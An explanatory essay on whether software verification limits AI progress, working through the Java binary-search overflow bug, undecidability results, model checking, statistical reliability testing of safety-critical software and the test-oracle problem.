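# Software Verification as a Bottleneck for AI

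## The claim, and what it means to verify software

Software verification means checking that a program meets its stated requirements. Programmers have done it since the first computers, mostly by running their programs and looking at the results, and they have always shipped programs with faults. Now that AI systems write a great deal of code, some people argue that the difficulty of verification will limit how fast AI advances. They reason that nobody can rely on an unchecked program, however quickly it was written, and that a machine that rewrites itself gains nothing unless some test can distinguish better versions from worse ones.

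The software tester Jason Arbon made the claim most plainly in *The Machines will Stumble*. He called software testing and validation "perhaps the largest unsolved problem in Computer Science" and predicted that this difficulty would save people from a machine takeover. The article is undated, but Arbon signed it from Appdiff, a company that started in 2015 according to GeekWire, and wrote of Stephen Hawking as still living, so it was written between 2015 and Hawking's death in March 2018. Appdiff sold an AI system for testing apps, so Arbon was working to automate the task that he expected to prevent a takeover.

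Arbon's argument starts from how AI systems learned at the time. People labelled thousands of videos "cat" or "dog", a program guessed the labels, and a training procedure adjusted the program's numbers and tested it again until most of the guesses were right. Arbon doubted that a program tested against human answers would end up much cleverer than humans. Even if one did, it would have to produce successors and test them to pick out the better ones. He compared this task to searching the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. A machine that could generate every possible program would generate the best one but have no way to recognise it. It could instead let the candidates compete in a simulated world, but whoever designed that world would already have decided what kind of candidate wins. Arbon's example was that a world full of tall trees produces giraffes.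 He concluded that testing each new generation would be "the limiting factor" on rapid self-improvement.

Arbon gave a few examples to show that testing is hard. Elon Musk attributed a delayed rocket launch to the time it took to verify the responses to system failures, Tesla regularly released software patches for its cars, and Hawking kept finding bugs in the speech software Intel built for him. These examples show that even rich and capable organisations find the work slow. But people did the checking in all of them, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a machine does it.

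Whether people can check the software AI writes is a separate question from whether AI can check its own successors. The answers could easily differ because the standards differ. A hospital that installs AI-written software needs it to be free of dangerous faults, whereas an AI system that improves itself needs only successors that are better overall, even if they have faults.

By 2026 Arbon himself was talking mostly about people checking AI's work. In TestGuild's podcast episode *Testing AI* (2026), he argued that AI is taking over coding and that the job left for people is to judge, on evidence, whether a product should ship. He also said that ten times as much generated code needs about a hundred times as much testing. Counting pairs gives the same ratio, since a program with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs of parts that could interfere with each other.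 Good engineers work hard to keep most parts from interfering, so the figure is better treated as a warning about how fast testing needs could grow than as a fixed rule.

### Binary search

The vocabulary of software verification is easiest to learn on a small program, and computer scientists have long used binary search. It finds a value in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating with what is left. In the list 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 47, 50, a search for 31 reads 20, then 47, then 31. Searching a billion items takes about thirty steps.

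Binary search is easy to get wrong, though it looks simple. Jon Bentley used to assign it as an exercise to professional programmers at Bell Labs and IBM, giving them a couple of hours to write it in any language they liked. Bentley wrote that ninety percent of them found bugs in their programs, in a passage that the summer school FLOLAC reprints in its course handouts. He also cited Donald Knuth's remark that the first binary search was published in 1946, but the first one without bugs didn't appear until 1962.

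To say that a program has a bug, one needs a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Bertrand Meyer, who built a series of quizzes around binary search for Communications of the ACM, gave a short specification for it. Given a sorted list, the program must return the position of an element equal to the wanted value, or 0 if the value does not occur in the list.

Verification means checking the program against that statement, while validation means checking the statement against what the users need. A program can pass verification even if the statement fails validation. Suppose a shop keeps its orders sorted by customer number, and one customer has three orders. Meyer's specification allows the program to return the position of any of them. If the shop wanted the earliest, the program is correct but does the wrong thing. Someone has to ask the shop to discover this, because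 the program matches its specification.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and judging the results with an oracle, the term for whatever decides whether an output is right. Binary search has a simple oracle, because a slower program can read the whole list from end to end and compare answers. A lot of software has no such oracle. Jonathan Bell, Christian Murphy and Gail Kaiser wrote in CrossTalk, a software journal of the US Air Force, about applications for which it is impossible or impractical to know the correct output for an arbitrary input.

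In these terms, Arbon's Library of Babel illustrates the lack of an oracle, which stems from the lack of a specification. A post on the software-testing site Satisfice argues that because nobody can define intelligence, testers can't know which features to test or whether those features are right.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, rather than a sample of inputs, to show that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. The proof for binary search rests mainly on showing that, at every step, if the wanted value is in the list, it is in the part not yet discarded. Bentley wrote such a proof and then tested the program as well. He published the proof in 1983 in his column in Communications of the ACM and included it in his book *Programming Pearls*.

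### The fault in the midpoint

The program still had a bug. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported it two decades after the book appeared. Bloch, then at Google, was not gloating, because he had written the binary search in Java's standard library and it contained the same bug. There it had lain for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. The fault is in the line that finds the middle of the remaining list:

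`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still being searched, and the line is mathematically correct. But an ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If a sum exceeds that limit, it wraps around to a negative number without warning.

The Java bug record at OpenJDK includes a program that triggers the fault. It makes a list of 1.1 billion bytes, all 0 except for a 1 at the end, and searches for the 1. The first five midpoints are correct, and each time the search moves to the upper half. By then `low` is 1,065,625,000 and `high` is 1,099,999,999. Their sum, 2,165,624,999, is too big to store, so the machine stores −2,129,342,297 instead. Half of that is about −1.06 billion, and the program crashes because no list has a negative position. Bloch noted that in C the same mistake makes the program read from the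 wrong place in memory, with unpredictable results.

As Meyer observed in a later instalment in Communications of the ACM, both ends of the range and the midpoint fit in the machine's integers, but the sum used to compute the midpoint overflows. The fix is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`, which is mathematically equivalent and stays within the safe range. Bloch's fix for C was also faulty, and he corrected it in 2008 after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined.

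Bentley had correctly proved that the program works if integers can be arbitrarily large. Terry Reedy (2009) defended him on this ground in a forum post. Bentley had verified a pseudocode version, Reedy wrote, and then translated it into a dialect of BASIC in which, as far as Reedy could tell, lists stopped at 32,767 elements and the sum could not overflow. On that account, the program became wrong when the same algorithm moved to languages and machines with other limits. Bentley himself, in the 1983 column that Meyer quotes, called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would show that the program was free of errors such as word overflow.

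Edsger Dijkstra had made the general point even earlier, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). Critics had complained that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, and he replied that the programmer should write down which properties of the arithmetic a proof relies on. For his own example, a program that divides a number a by another, he wrote one line requiring the machine to handle whole numbers exactly from 0 to 2a. The matching line for Bentley's program would have required the machine to handle whole numbers exactly up to twice the last position in the list. Anyone porting the program to Java could have compared that line with the size of a Java integer and seen that the program could fail on very long lists.

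Verification engineers now call everything that a proof takes for granted its trusted base, including the specification, the model of the machine and the software that checks the proof. OpenJML, which checks Java programs against written specifications, warns by default about arithmetic that could overflow. Trying to prove binary search correct with a modern tool would probably reveal the overflow in the midpoint calculation immediately. But a tool can only check the properties that someone has thought to put into it, so it could still miss other unstated assumptions.

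### What testing can show

Tests also missed the fault. Bloch wrote that a list of a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s, so nobody tried one. Even after the repair, the test was hard to run. Java's test collection includes a file, *Big.java*, that checks that the bug has not returned. In it, Martin Buchholz left a comment that a proper test "requires too much memory" and suggested a machine that could spare 25 gigabytes.

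Dijkstra used a circuit at his university to show why testing every possible input is impractical. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so it had 2^54 possible pairs of inputs. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Over its whole working life, the circuit would therefore perform almost none of the multiplications that people trusted it to get right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

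Dijkstra's remark holds for nearly all useful software, but taken literally it is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many inputs, one can prove it correct by trying them all. Faster machines have made this practical in more cases. At a billion multiplications a second, the test that Dijkstra said would take 10,000 years takes about seven months on one processor, or an afternoon on a thousand. An article in ACM Queue notes that one can test a square root on every 32-bit value in reasonable time. But each extra bit of input doubles the work, so at a billion tests a second, all the 32-bit values take about four seconds and all the 64-bit values take nearly six centuries. Binary search is far harder to test this way because its input is an entire list, and there are more than 10^89 sorted lists of just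 ten 32-bit numbers.

Model checking is a partial way around this problem. *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* (Meyer, 2020) describes how it checks every case, but on a simplified version of the program that engineers design to keep the number of cases manageable. If the simplified version has no bug, neither does the original, but if it has one, somebody must still work out whether the bug is also in the original.

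Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the program's structure instead of treating it as a sealed box. A reader who asks how large `low + high` can get in the midpoint line will find the fault in a minute, without testing a billion-element list. He also explained why small parts deserve such care. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

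Bloch concluded that a program must be tested even if it has been proved correct. The binary search bug supports him, up to a point. A proof covers every input, but only on the machine its author had in mind. Tests run on the real machine but try only a few inputs, so they missed a bug that appeared only with an enormous list. The fix took one line, but only after someone had done the harder work of recognising that the size of an integer belonged in the requirements.

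Theorems can show what no checker can do for all programs, though someone may still be able to do it for a particular one. Statistics can show how much testing is needed for a given level of confidence. Accident reports, proof projects and audits show which faults got past careful people and how much work it takes to keep them out. Controlled experiments and field data show how well people and AI systems find faults today. Measurements of AI doing AI research bear most directly on whether AI systems can test their successors quickly enough to keep improving.

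## Theory: what no general checker can decide

No checker can correctly determine, in finite time, whether a program meets its specification for every program and every specification. Such a checker would remove the bottleneck, but it is impossible even if the only specification it must handle is that the program eventually stops.

### The halting problem

It can be hard to tell whether a program will ever stop. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if such a number exists, so determining whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

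Suppose somebody had nevertheless written a program `halts(p, x)` that always gives the right answer. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, and returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. Programs can take other programs as input, as compilers do, so a programmer could build `halts` into a second program. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual construction:

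```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) returns "yes", loop forever
    if halts(p, p) returns "no", stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns "yes" and stops if `halts` returns "no", so either answer is wrong. Everything in `contrary` except the call to `halts` is trivial to write, so `halts` must be the impossible part.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. For any one program and input, though, either a one-line program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Patching `halts` to recognise `contrary` doesn't make it correct in every case, because somebody can write a new contrary program around the patched version.

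Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hamkins and Nenu accept the credit with qualifications, because the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will print digits forever, and that none can tell whether it will ever print a given symbol. The question about the symbol is easy to translate into one about halting. Stephen Kleene published the argument about halting itself in 1952, and *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) traces the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

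A computer has also checked the proof. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided their theorem prover through it with a series of definitions and lemmas, which took the machine 75 minutes. They pointed out that the obvious version of the argument has a gap. The supposed halting checker might already contain a subroutine with the same name as the contrary program, and combining the two would then change how one of them behaves. Boyer and Moore had to construct names that could not clash. A human reader would probably have accepted the argument despite this gap, and the same kind of slip causes bugs in real programs.

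### From halting to everything else

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program ever outputs a negative number, or whether it meets Meyer's specification for binary search. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "while", which is easy to check.

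For example, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program meets Meyer's specification of binary search. To find out whether a program *a* stops on an input *i*, someone could write a program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then does a correct binary search on the user's list. If *a* stops on *i*, *t* completes the search and meets the specification. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns a position and so fails the specification. Checking *t* would therefore determine whether *a* stops on *i*. That would solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

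The same construction works for other properties if the binary search is replaced with any program that has the property. If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, as with "never outputs a negative number", t ends with a program that lacks the property instead, and this reverses what each verdict means.

Rice showed that the difficulty remains even for programs that are certain to finish. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program a for n steps, and return 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but it returns 1 for some n if and only if a eventually stops, so deciding whether it ever returns 1 is the halting problem again. Getting 0 for the first billion values of n would not settle the question, because a might stop later.

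An automatic checker for arbitrary programs must therefore miss some faults, reject some correct programs, or sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Java's compiler rejects some correct programs because it refuses any program that stores text in an integer variable, even if that line could never run. Programmers accept this because the correct programs it rejects are easy to rewrite.

Rice's theorem applies to AI systems, however capable, just as it does to any other program. It would prevent a machine from correctly judging every volume in Arbon's Library of Babel. But an AI system that writes software needs to judge only the programs it writes, and Rice himself noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions."

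### Why finite memory is little help

These proofs assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed number of bits, so its memory can be in only a finite number of states. If a program that receives no outside input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. It must therefore either stop or return to an earlier state within as many steps as the machine has states. A checker could in principle run the program for that many steps and see which happens, so halting is decidable for real computers.

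Checking every state is useless as a general method because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. Three hundred bits, less than ten 32-bit integers take up, allow 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. At a billion steps a second, going through them all would take more than 10^73 years. For a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about twenty billion digits.

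The argument using `contrary` also applies to machines with finite memory. Suppose a checker could judge every program that fits on a certain machine, and the checker itself fit on that machine with a little room to spare. Somebody could then build `contrary` around it on the same machine and get the same contradiction. So a checker that covers all programs up to a given size must need more memory than those programs do.

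### Model checking and the state explosion

Model checking, which checks every case of a simplified program, makes exhaustive search practical for some systems. Its inventors described it in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009). An engineer supplies a model, which consists of the possible states and the moves between them, and a property written in temporal logic, a notation that can express "always" and "eventually". If two processes share a printer, for example, the engineer might require that they never hold it at the same time and that a process that asks for it eventually gets it. The tool searches the states and either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Clarke wrote that some people use model checking just for the counterexamples.

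For one widely used temporal logic, the search time grows only in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the property. But models can become enormous. Ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, and an eleventh process multiplies that by ten. Researchers call this the state explosion. It is unavoidable in the worst case, unless every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved quickly (that is, unless P equals PSPACE). A tool that stores the states one by one can handle about a million.

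Symbolic search stores formulas that describe sets of states instead of storing each state separately. The formula "the first bit is 0" describes half of the 2^300 states of a 300-bit machine. The tool starts with a formula for the initial states, computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, and repeats until no new states appear. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan realised that a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram made this practical. The method soon handled systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements reached 10^120, the number of states in about 400 bits of memory.

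The method depends on regularity in the system, and some systems have too little of it. For the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, however it is arranged. Dijkstra's multiplier, which had too many inputs to test, is therefore also poorly suited to this kind of symbolic search.

Bounded search looks only for failures that occur within some number of steps, k. The tool writes one long logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a failure exists, and passes it to a solver, a program built for such formulas. Clarke described a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, which allow more than 10^2,800 states. The formula had four million variables, and the solver found the shortest failure, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. But when the solver finds nothing, a failure could still occur at step k + 1. Searching beyond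 a certain length is pointless, but computing that length appears to be hard as well.

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the engineer hopes are irrelevant. Suppose a variable x starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, and the requirement is that x never equals 7. An abstraction that records only whether x is greater than 5 cannot distinguish 6 from 7, so the tool raises a false alarm that x might reach 7. An abstraction that records whether x is even or odd is enough to prove the requirement, even though x has infinitely many possible values.

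For requirements about all possible runs, the only errors abstraction introduces are false alarms. Some tools, including Microsoft's SLAM, test each counterexample on the original program and use the false ones to refine the abstraction. Nobody can guarantee that this refinement will finish for programs with unlimited memory, because a refinement process that always finished with the right answer would decide what Rice proved undecidable.

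Many automatic tools now use such methods, and they compete every year on C and Java programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition, the largest comparison of such tools so far. The organisers also evaluate validators, programs that check the evidence a verifier gives for its verdict.

### Choosing the program and demanding a proof

The theorems apply to a checker that must handle any program it is given. Rice's theorem does not prevent engineers from using only programs whose loops clearly end. A loop that runs once for each item in a list obviously ends, and a programmer who cannot explain why some other loop ends can rewrite it until the reason is clear.

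The engineer can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed list of rules. Checking it means comparing each line with the rules, which requires no insight. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI system wrote the proof, and the author doesn't have to be trustworthy. The work of checking grows with the number and size of the steps, but a proof can be very long. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, mentions one of 200 terabytes.

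Finding a proof is harder than checking one. If there are ten plausible moves at each of thirty steps, there are 10^30 possible sequences. A program could list all possible proofs in order of length, and it would eventually reach any proof that exists, but if there is none it would search forever. No program can compute, for every statement, a length at which it is safe to give up, because that limit would make it possible to decide which statements are provable. Turing's paper showed that no program can decide this, even for the basic logic that mathematicians use. A more capable AI system can greatly shorten the search by choosing better moves to try, and the checker can stay as simple as before.

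Some true statements about programs have no proof in a given system of axioms, and the halting problem shows why. Suppose a system proved no falsehoods and could prove every true statement of the form "program p never stops on input x". One could then decide whether p stops on x by running it while searching through all proofs for one that it never stops. Eventually, either p would stop or the search would find a proof. Since halting is undecidable, there must be programs that run forever although the system cannot prove it. Adding axioms settles some of these cases, but the same argument applies to the enlarged system.

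This limit, a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, probably matters little in ordinary engineering. People usually have some reason to think a program they write will work, and a sound reason can usually be turned into a proof. The limit may matter more for a program that works for no reason anyone can state, though an engineer would usually run out of resources searching for a proof before reaching the limit.

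### Who checks the checker

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that verification has a more basic limit than any of these. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it. That verifier might contain a mistake, so another verifier must check it, and so on without end. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error could make it approve itself. The chain typically stops at a single person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking raises the probability that a result is correct but never brings it to 100 percent.

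Yampolskiy then applies the argument to AI. Because an AI system can act as a verifier and no verifier is beyond doubt, he concludes that AI is unverifiable and "potentially unsafe". He adds that more capable systems are less likely to be predictable, controllable or verifiable, and that self-improving software is a particular challenge.

The regress is real, but it applies equally to a pocket calculator and a schoolchild's long division, so it cannot show that AI is harder to verify than anything else. It also doesn't measure how much doubt remains or how long it would take to reduce it. The claim about capability would make AI a special case, but Yampolskiy proposes it without proving it, and it conflates predicting a system's output with checking it. Nobody can predict the next move of a chess program that plays better than any human, yet a few lines of code can check that the move is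 legal. His paper has a stronger point in a quotation from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who warn that it may be impossible even to define which features of the environment an AI system's model must include. A perfect verifier would not remove this difficulty, because it lies in writing the specification.

Yampolskiy concedes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". One way to get assurance with less effort is to keep the part that must be trusted very small. Users of the proof assistant Lean rely on elaborate automation to find proofs, and that automation may well have bugs, but a small program called the kernel checks every step of each finished proof. If the kernel is correct, a bug in the automation can waste a user's time but cannot cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

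The kernel could still be wrong, and audits have found faults in checkers and in the software they run on. Lean's developers therefore encourage others to write their own kernels. By June 2026 there were several, including the original in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. If three kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only one bad proof in a billion. In practice their errors are unlikely to be wholly unrelated, since the programmers all implement the same logic and may misunderstand the same part of it.

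Independent kernels also cannot detect a mistaken assumption in the theorem. A formal version of Bentley's proof, which assumes that integers have no size limit, would pass them all.

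## Statistics: how much confidence testing can buy

A program that has run for years without failing is probably reliable, even if nobody has proved it correct. We can use statistics to estimate how reliable it is from how long it has run. This evidence is often enough for ordinary software, but rarely enough for software that must almost never fail.

### How long a test must run

Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Since nobody can predict when such inputs will arrive, engineers treat failures as random events. If failures happen at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that the program runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt).

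A tester who wants to claim, with confidence C, that the failure rate is below r should make the test long enough that a program with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of passing. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3. A program must therefore run for about 3,000 hours, or four months, without failing before testers can claim that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours.

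Airliners have a much stricter target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, limits the probability of catastrophic failures, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to about 10^−9 per flight hour. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the program, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel.

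In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the target reasonable, though it sounds extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was 10^−9 failures per ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. A program that just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still mean waiting 114 years, and one failure is poor evidence. To distinguish a program that meets the target from one ten times worse,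 with small chances of error either way, testers would need to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years.

The length of the test depends on how often the program handles an input. A flight-control program reads about ten inputs a second, so to meet Butler and Finelli's target it must fail on fewer than three inputs in 10^15. A program that handles one input a day can fail on a far larger share of them and still meet the same target. If each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be about 16 months for the once-a-day program, compared with 1.14 million years for the flight-control program. But Butler and Finelli warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and engineers can't slow down an aircraft's controls to make them easier to test.

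Testing can support less demanding targets. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand. Under British guidance from 1991, they were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the same formula, 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

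Choosing between two versions of an AI system is often easier still, because the tester can compare how often they succeed. If one version completes 50% of its tasks and the other 55%, testing each on about 1,600 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But checking that the better version won't do something disastrous once in a billion tasks still takes three billion tasks.

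### What a failure-free record is worth

The 95% describes the test. A program with the failure rate the tester wants to rule out would pass only one time in twenty. This does not mean that a program that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the program was to be good enough before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program and considers every failure rate equally likely. After the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, high rates have become less believable. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible, Littlewood and Strigini found that the chance of surviving a further t hours is

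t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, one chance in 11 of running for another 10,000, and about one in 1,000 of running for another million. An observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing before expecting an even chance of another billion.

Treating every failure rate as equally likely means taking absurdly high ones seriously, and an engineer usually knows something about the programmers and their methods. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this assumption was unrealistic, so they also asked what an engineer must already believe for 1,000 failure-free hours of testing to justify an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the engineer had to give the program a 46% chance before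 the test. The test raised this to 50%, so almost all the confidence came from what the engineer already believed.

It could come from the developers' track record, but that record is usually too short. If a method has worked on all of its n previous projects, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it works on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next program falls short. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the earlier programs reached the extreme reliability in question, and for most methods there is little evidence that they did.

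Proofs could supply more of the missing confidence, especially if people knew how often proofs go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Regulators have had to approve aircraft without such evidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process of defining the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini described the older version of this policy as demanding a very low failure probability and then adopting "some other, insufficient method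 of certification", which some people called a caricature. The process may well produce software that meets the target, and some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but people learned how reliable they were only after customers had used many copies for a long time.

### What cheap computing changes

A modern company could run the 3 × 10^9 hours of testing in a simulator. A million processors, each simulating one aircraft in real time, would finish in about four months. At one cent per processor-hour, this would cost about $30 million. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the budget.

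The calculation still assumes that the program does not change, that the test inputs resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. Cheap computing helps mainly with the first assumption, because the program can be retested after each change.

A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Successive repairs also bring smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Using test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated that the average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. Between those two points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the program became less than four times as reliable. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused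 an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli asked whether a tester could at least predict reliability from how quickly a program improves. In an experiment they examined, programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

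Cheap computing lets testers start again after each change, but frequent changes leave less time to test each version. A company that changed its program every day and tested each version for a day on a million processors would collect 24 million hours of testing per version. That supports a claim of less than one failure per eight million hours, which is excellent for most purposes, but the aviation target is 125 times stricter. AI systems that produce new versions faster reduce the test hours per version unless the computing available for tests grows at the same pace.

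More computing does not make the inputs realistic. Suppose real aircraft meet some combination of weather and broken sensors once in 100 million hours, and the program always fails when they do. Its failure rate is then at least 10^−8 per hour, ten times the target. If the simulator's designers never thought of that combination, the program can pass a test of any length. Real use can also miss a fault. Java's binary search worked for about nine years before the midpoint fault broke someone's program, because hardly anyone in those years searched a list of more than a billion elements.

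Computing power also does not ensure that anyone notices the failures. Doubling the length of a test makes up for checks that miss half of the failures at random, but no test is long enough to reveal a kind of failure that the checks always miss.

### The oracle problem

Noticing every failure requires an oracle, which many programs lack. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called some of these programs "non-testable" because people write them to find answers they don't already know. For example, users of a program that predicts a hurricane's path can wait to see where the hurricane goes, but even a correct program could predict the wrong path if it was given bad measurements.

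In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed almost 700 publications on test oracles and related topics, and described the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for test automation. Researchers had spent nearly four decades learning to generate test inputs automatically, but a generated input is of little use until someone knows what the program should do with it.

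When no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge the outputs. At a minute each, the 30,000 tests for the reactor shutdown system would take 500 hours, which is tedious but feasible. Three billion tests would take 5,700 years of nonstop work.

Some failures, such as a crash, are obvious for almost any program. Fuzzing, which tests a program with very many automatically generated inputs, relies mostly on these failures, so a program that returns a wrong answer without one will pass. Given a long enough list, fuzzing would catch the midpoint fault in Java, but it might miss the same fault in C, where the program does not always crash.

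A tester can also compare the program with another one that does the same job, such as a slower and simpler version or, if an AI system rewrote an existing program, the original. If the outputs differ, at least one program is probably wrong, though somebody must find out which. If the outputs agree, both programs could still be wrong, since separately written programs can share a mistake. Developers often use the previous version of a program as the oracle for the next. This works well for parts that should behave as before, but old faults pass as correct and new features have nothing to be compared with.

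When testers have nothing to compare a program's outputs with, they may still be able to check a general property of those outputs. For example, e^a multiplied by e^(−a) is always 1, so a tester can run a program that computes e^a on 0.3 and on −0.3 and multiply the results, without knowing what either result should be. Researchers call this metamorphic testing. It also works outside mathematics. A search for pages that contain either of two phrases should return at least as many results as a search for one of them. But a program that mistakenly computed 2^a would pass every test of the exponential property, because 2^a times 2^(−a) is also 1. A tester needs enough properties to exclude the wrong programs, and Barr and colleagues reported that people usually have to find these properties by hand.

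Software can suggest some of the properties that a program should have. A tool called Daikon monitors a program as it runs and lists statements that were true every time, such as "this variable is never negative". Some will be true only because of the chosen inputs, and some will describe a fault that was present throughout. People then have to pick out the statements that ought to be true, and they do it badly. In one study that Barr and colleagues cited, people misclassified half of the incorrect statements Daikon had inferred about a set of Java programs.

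An AI system could take over much of this judging. Suppose it checked three billion correct outputs and wrongly rejected one in a million. People would have 3,000 false alarms to investigate, which at ten minutes each would take another 500 hours. A more serious danger is that the AI would judge outputs by the same mistaken assumption about what users wanted that the program was built on, and so raise no alarm. Automation can therefore greatly reduce the work of running tests and judging outputs while leaving the specification as uncertain as before.

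### Testing combinations of a few settings

A tester who only wants to find faults, without estimating a failure rate, can choose inputs much more efficiently. A device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values, has 10^20 combinations, far too many to try. But a fault usually depends on only a few settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that happened when an altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and a flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Any test with both conditions would reveal it, whatever the other settings were.

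One test can cover many combinations at once. Three switches, each off (0) or on (1), can be set in eight ways, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include every possible setting of every pair of switches. They will therefore expose any fault that depends on only one or two switches, but will miss a fault that appears only when all three are on.

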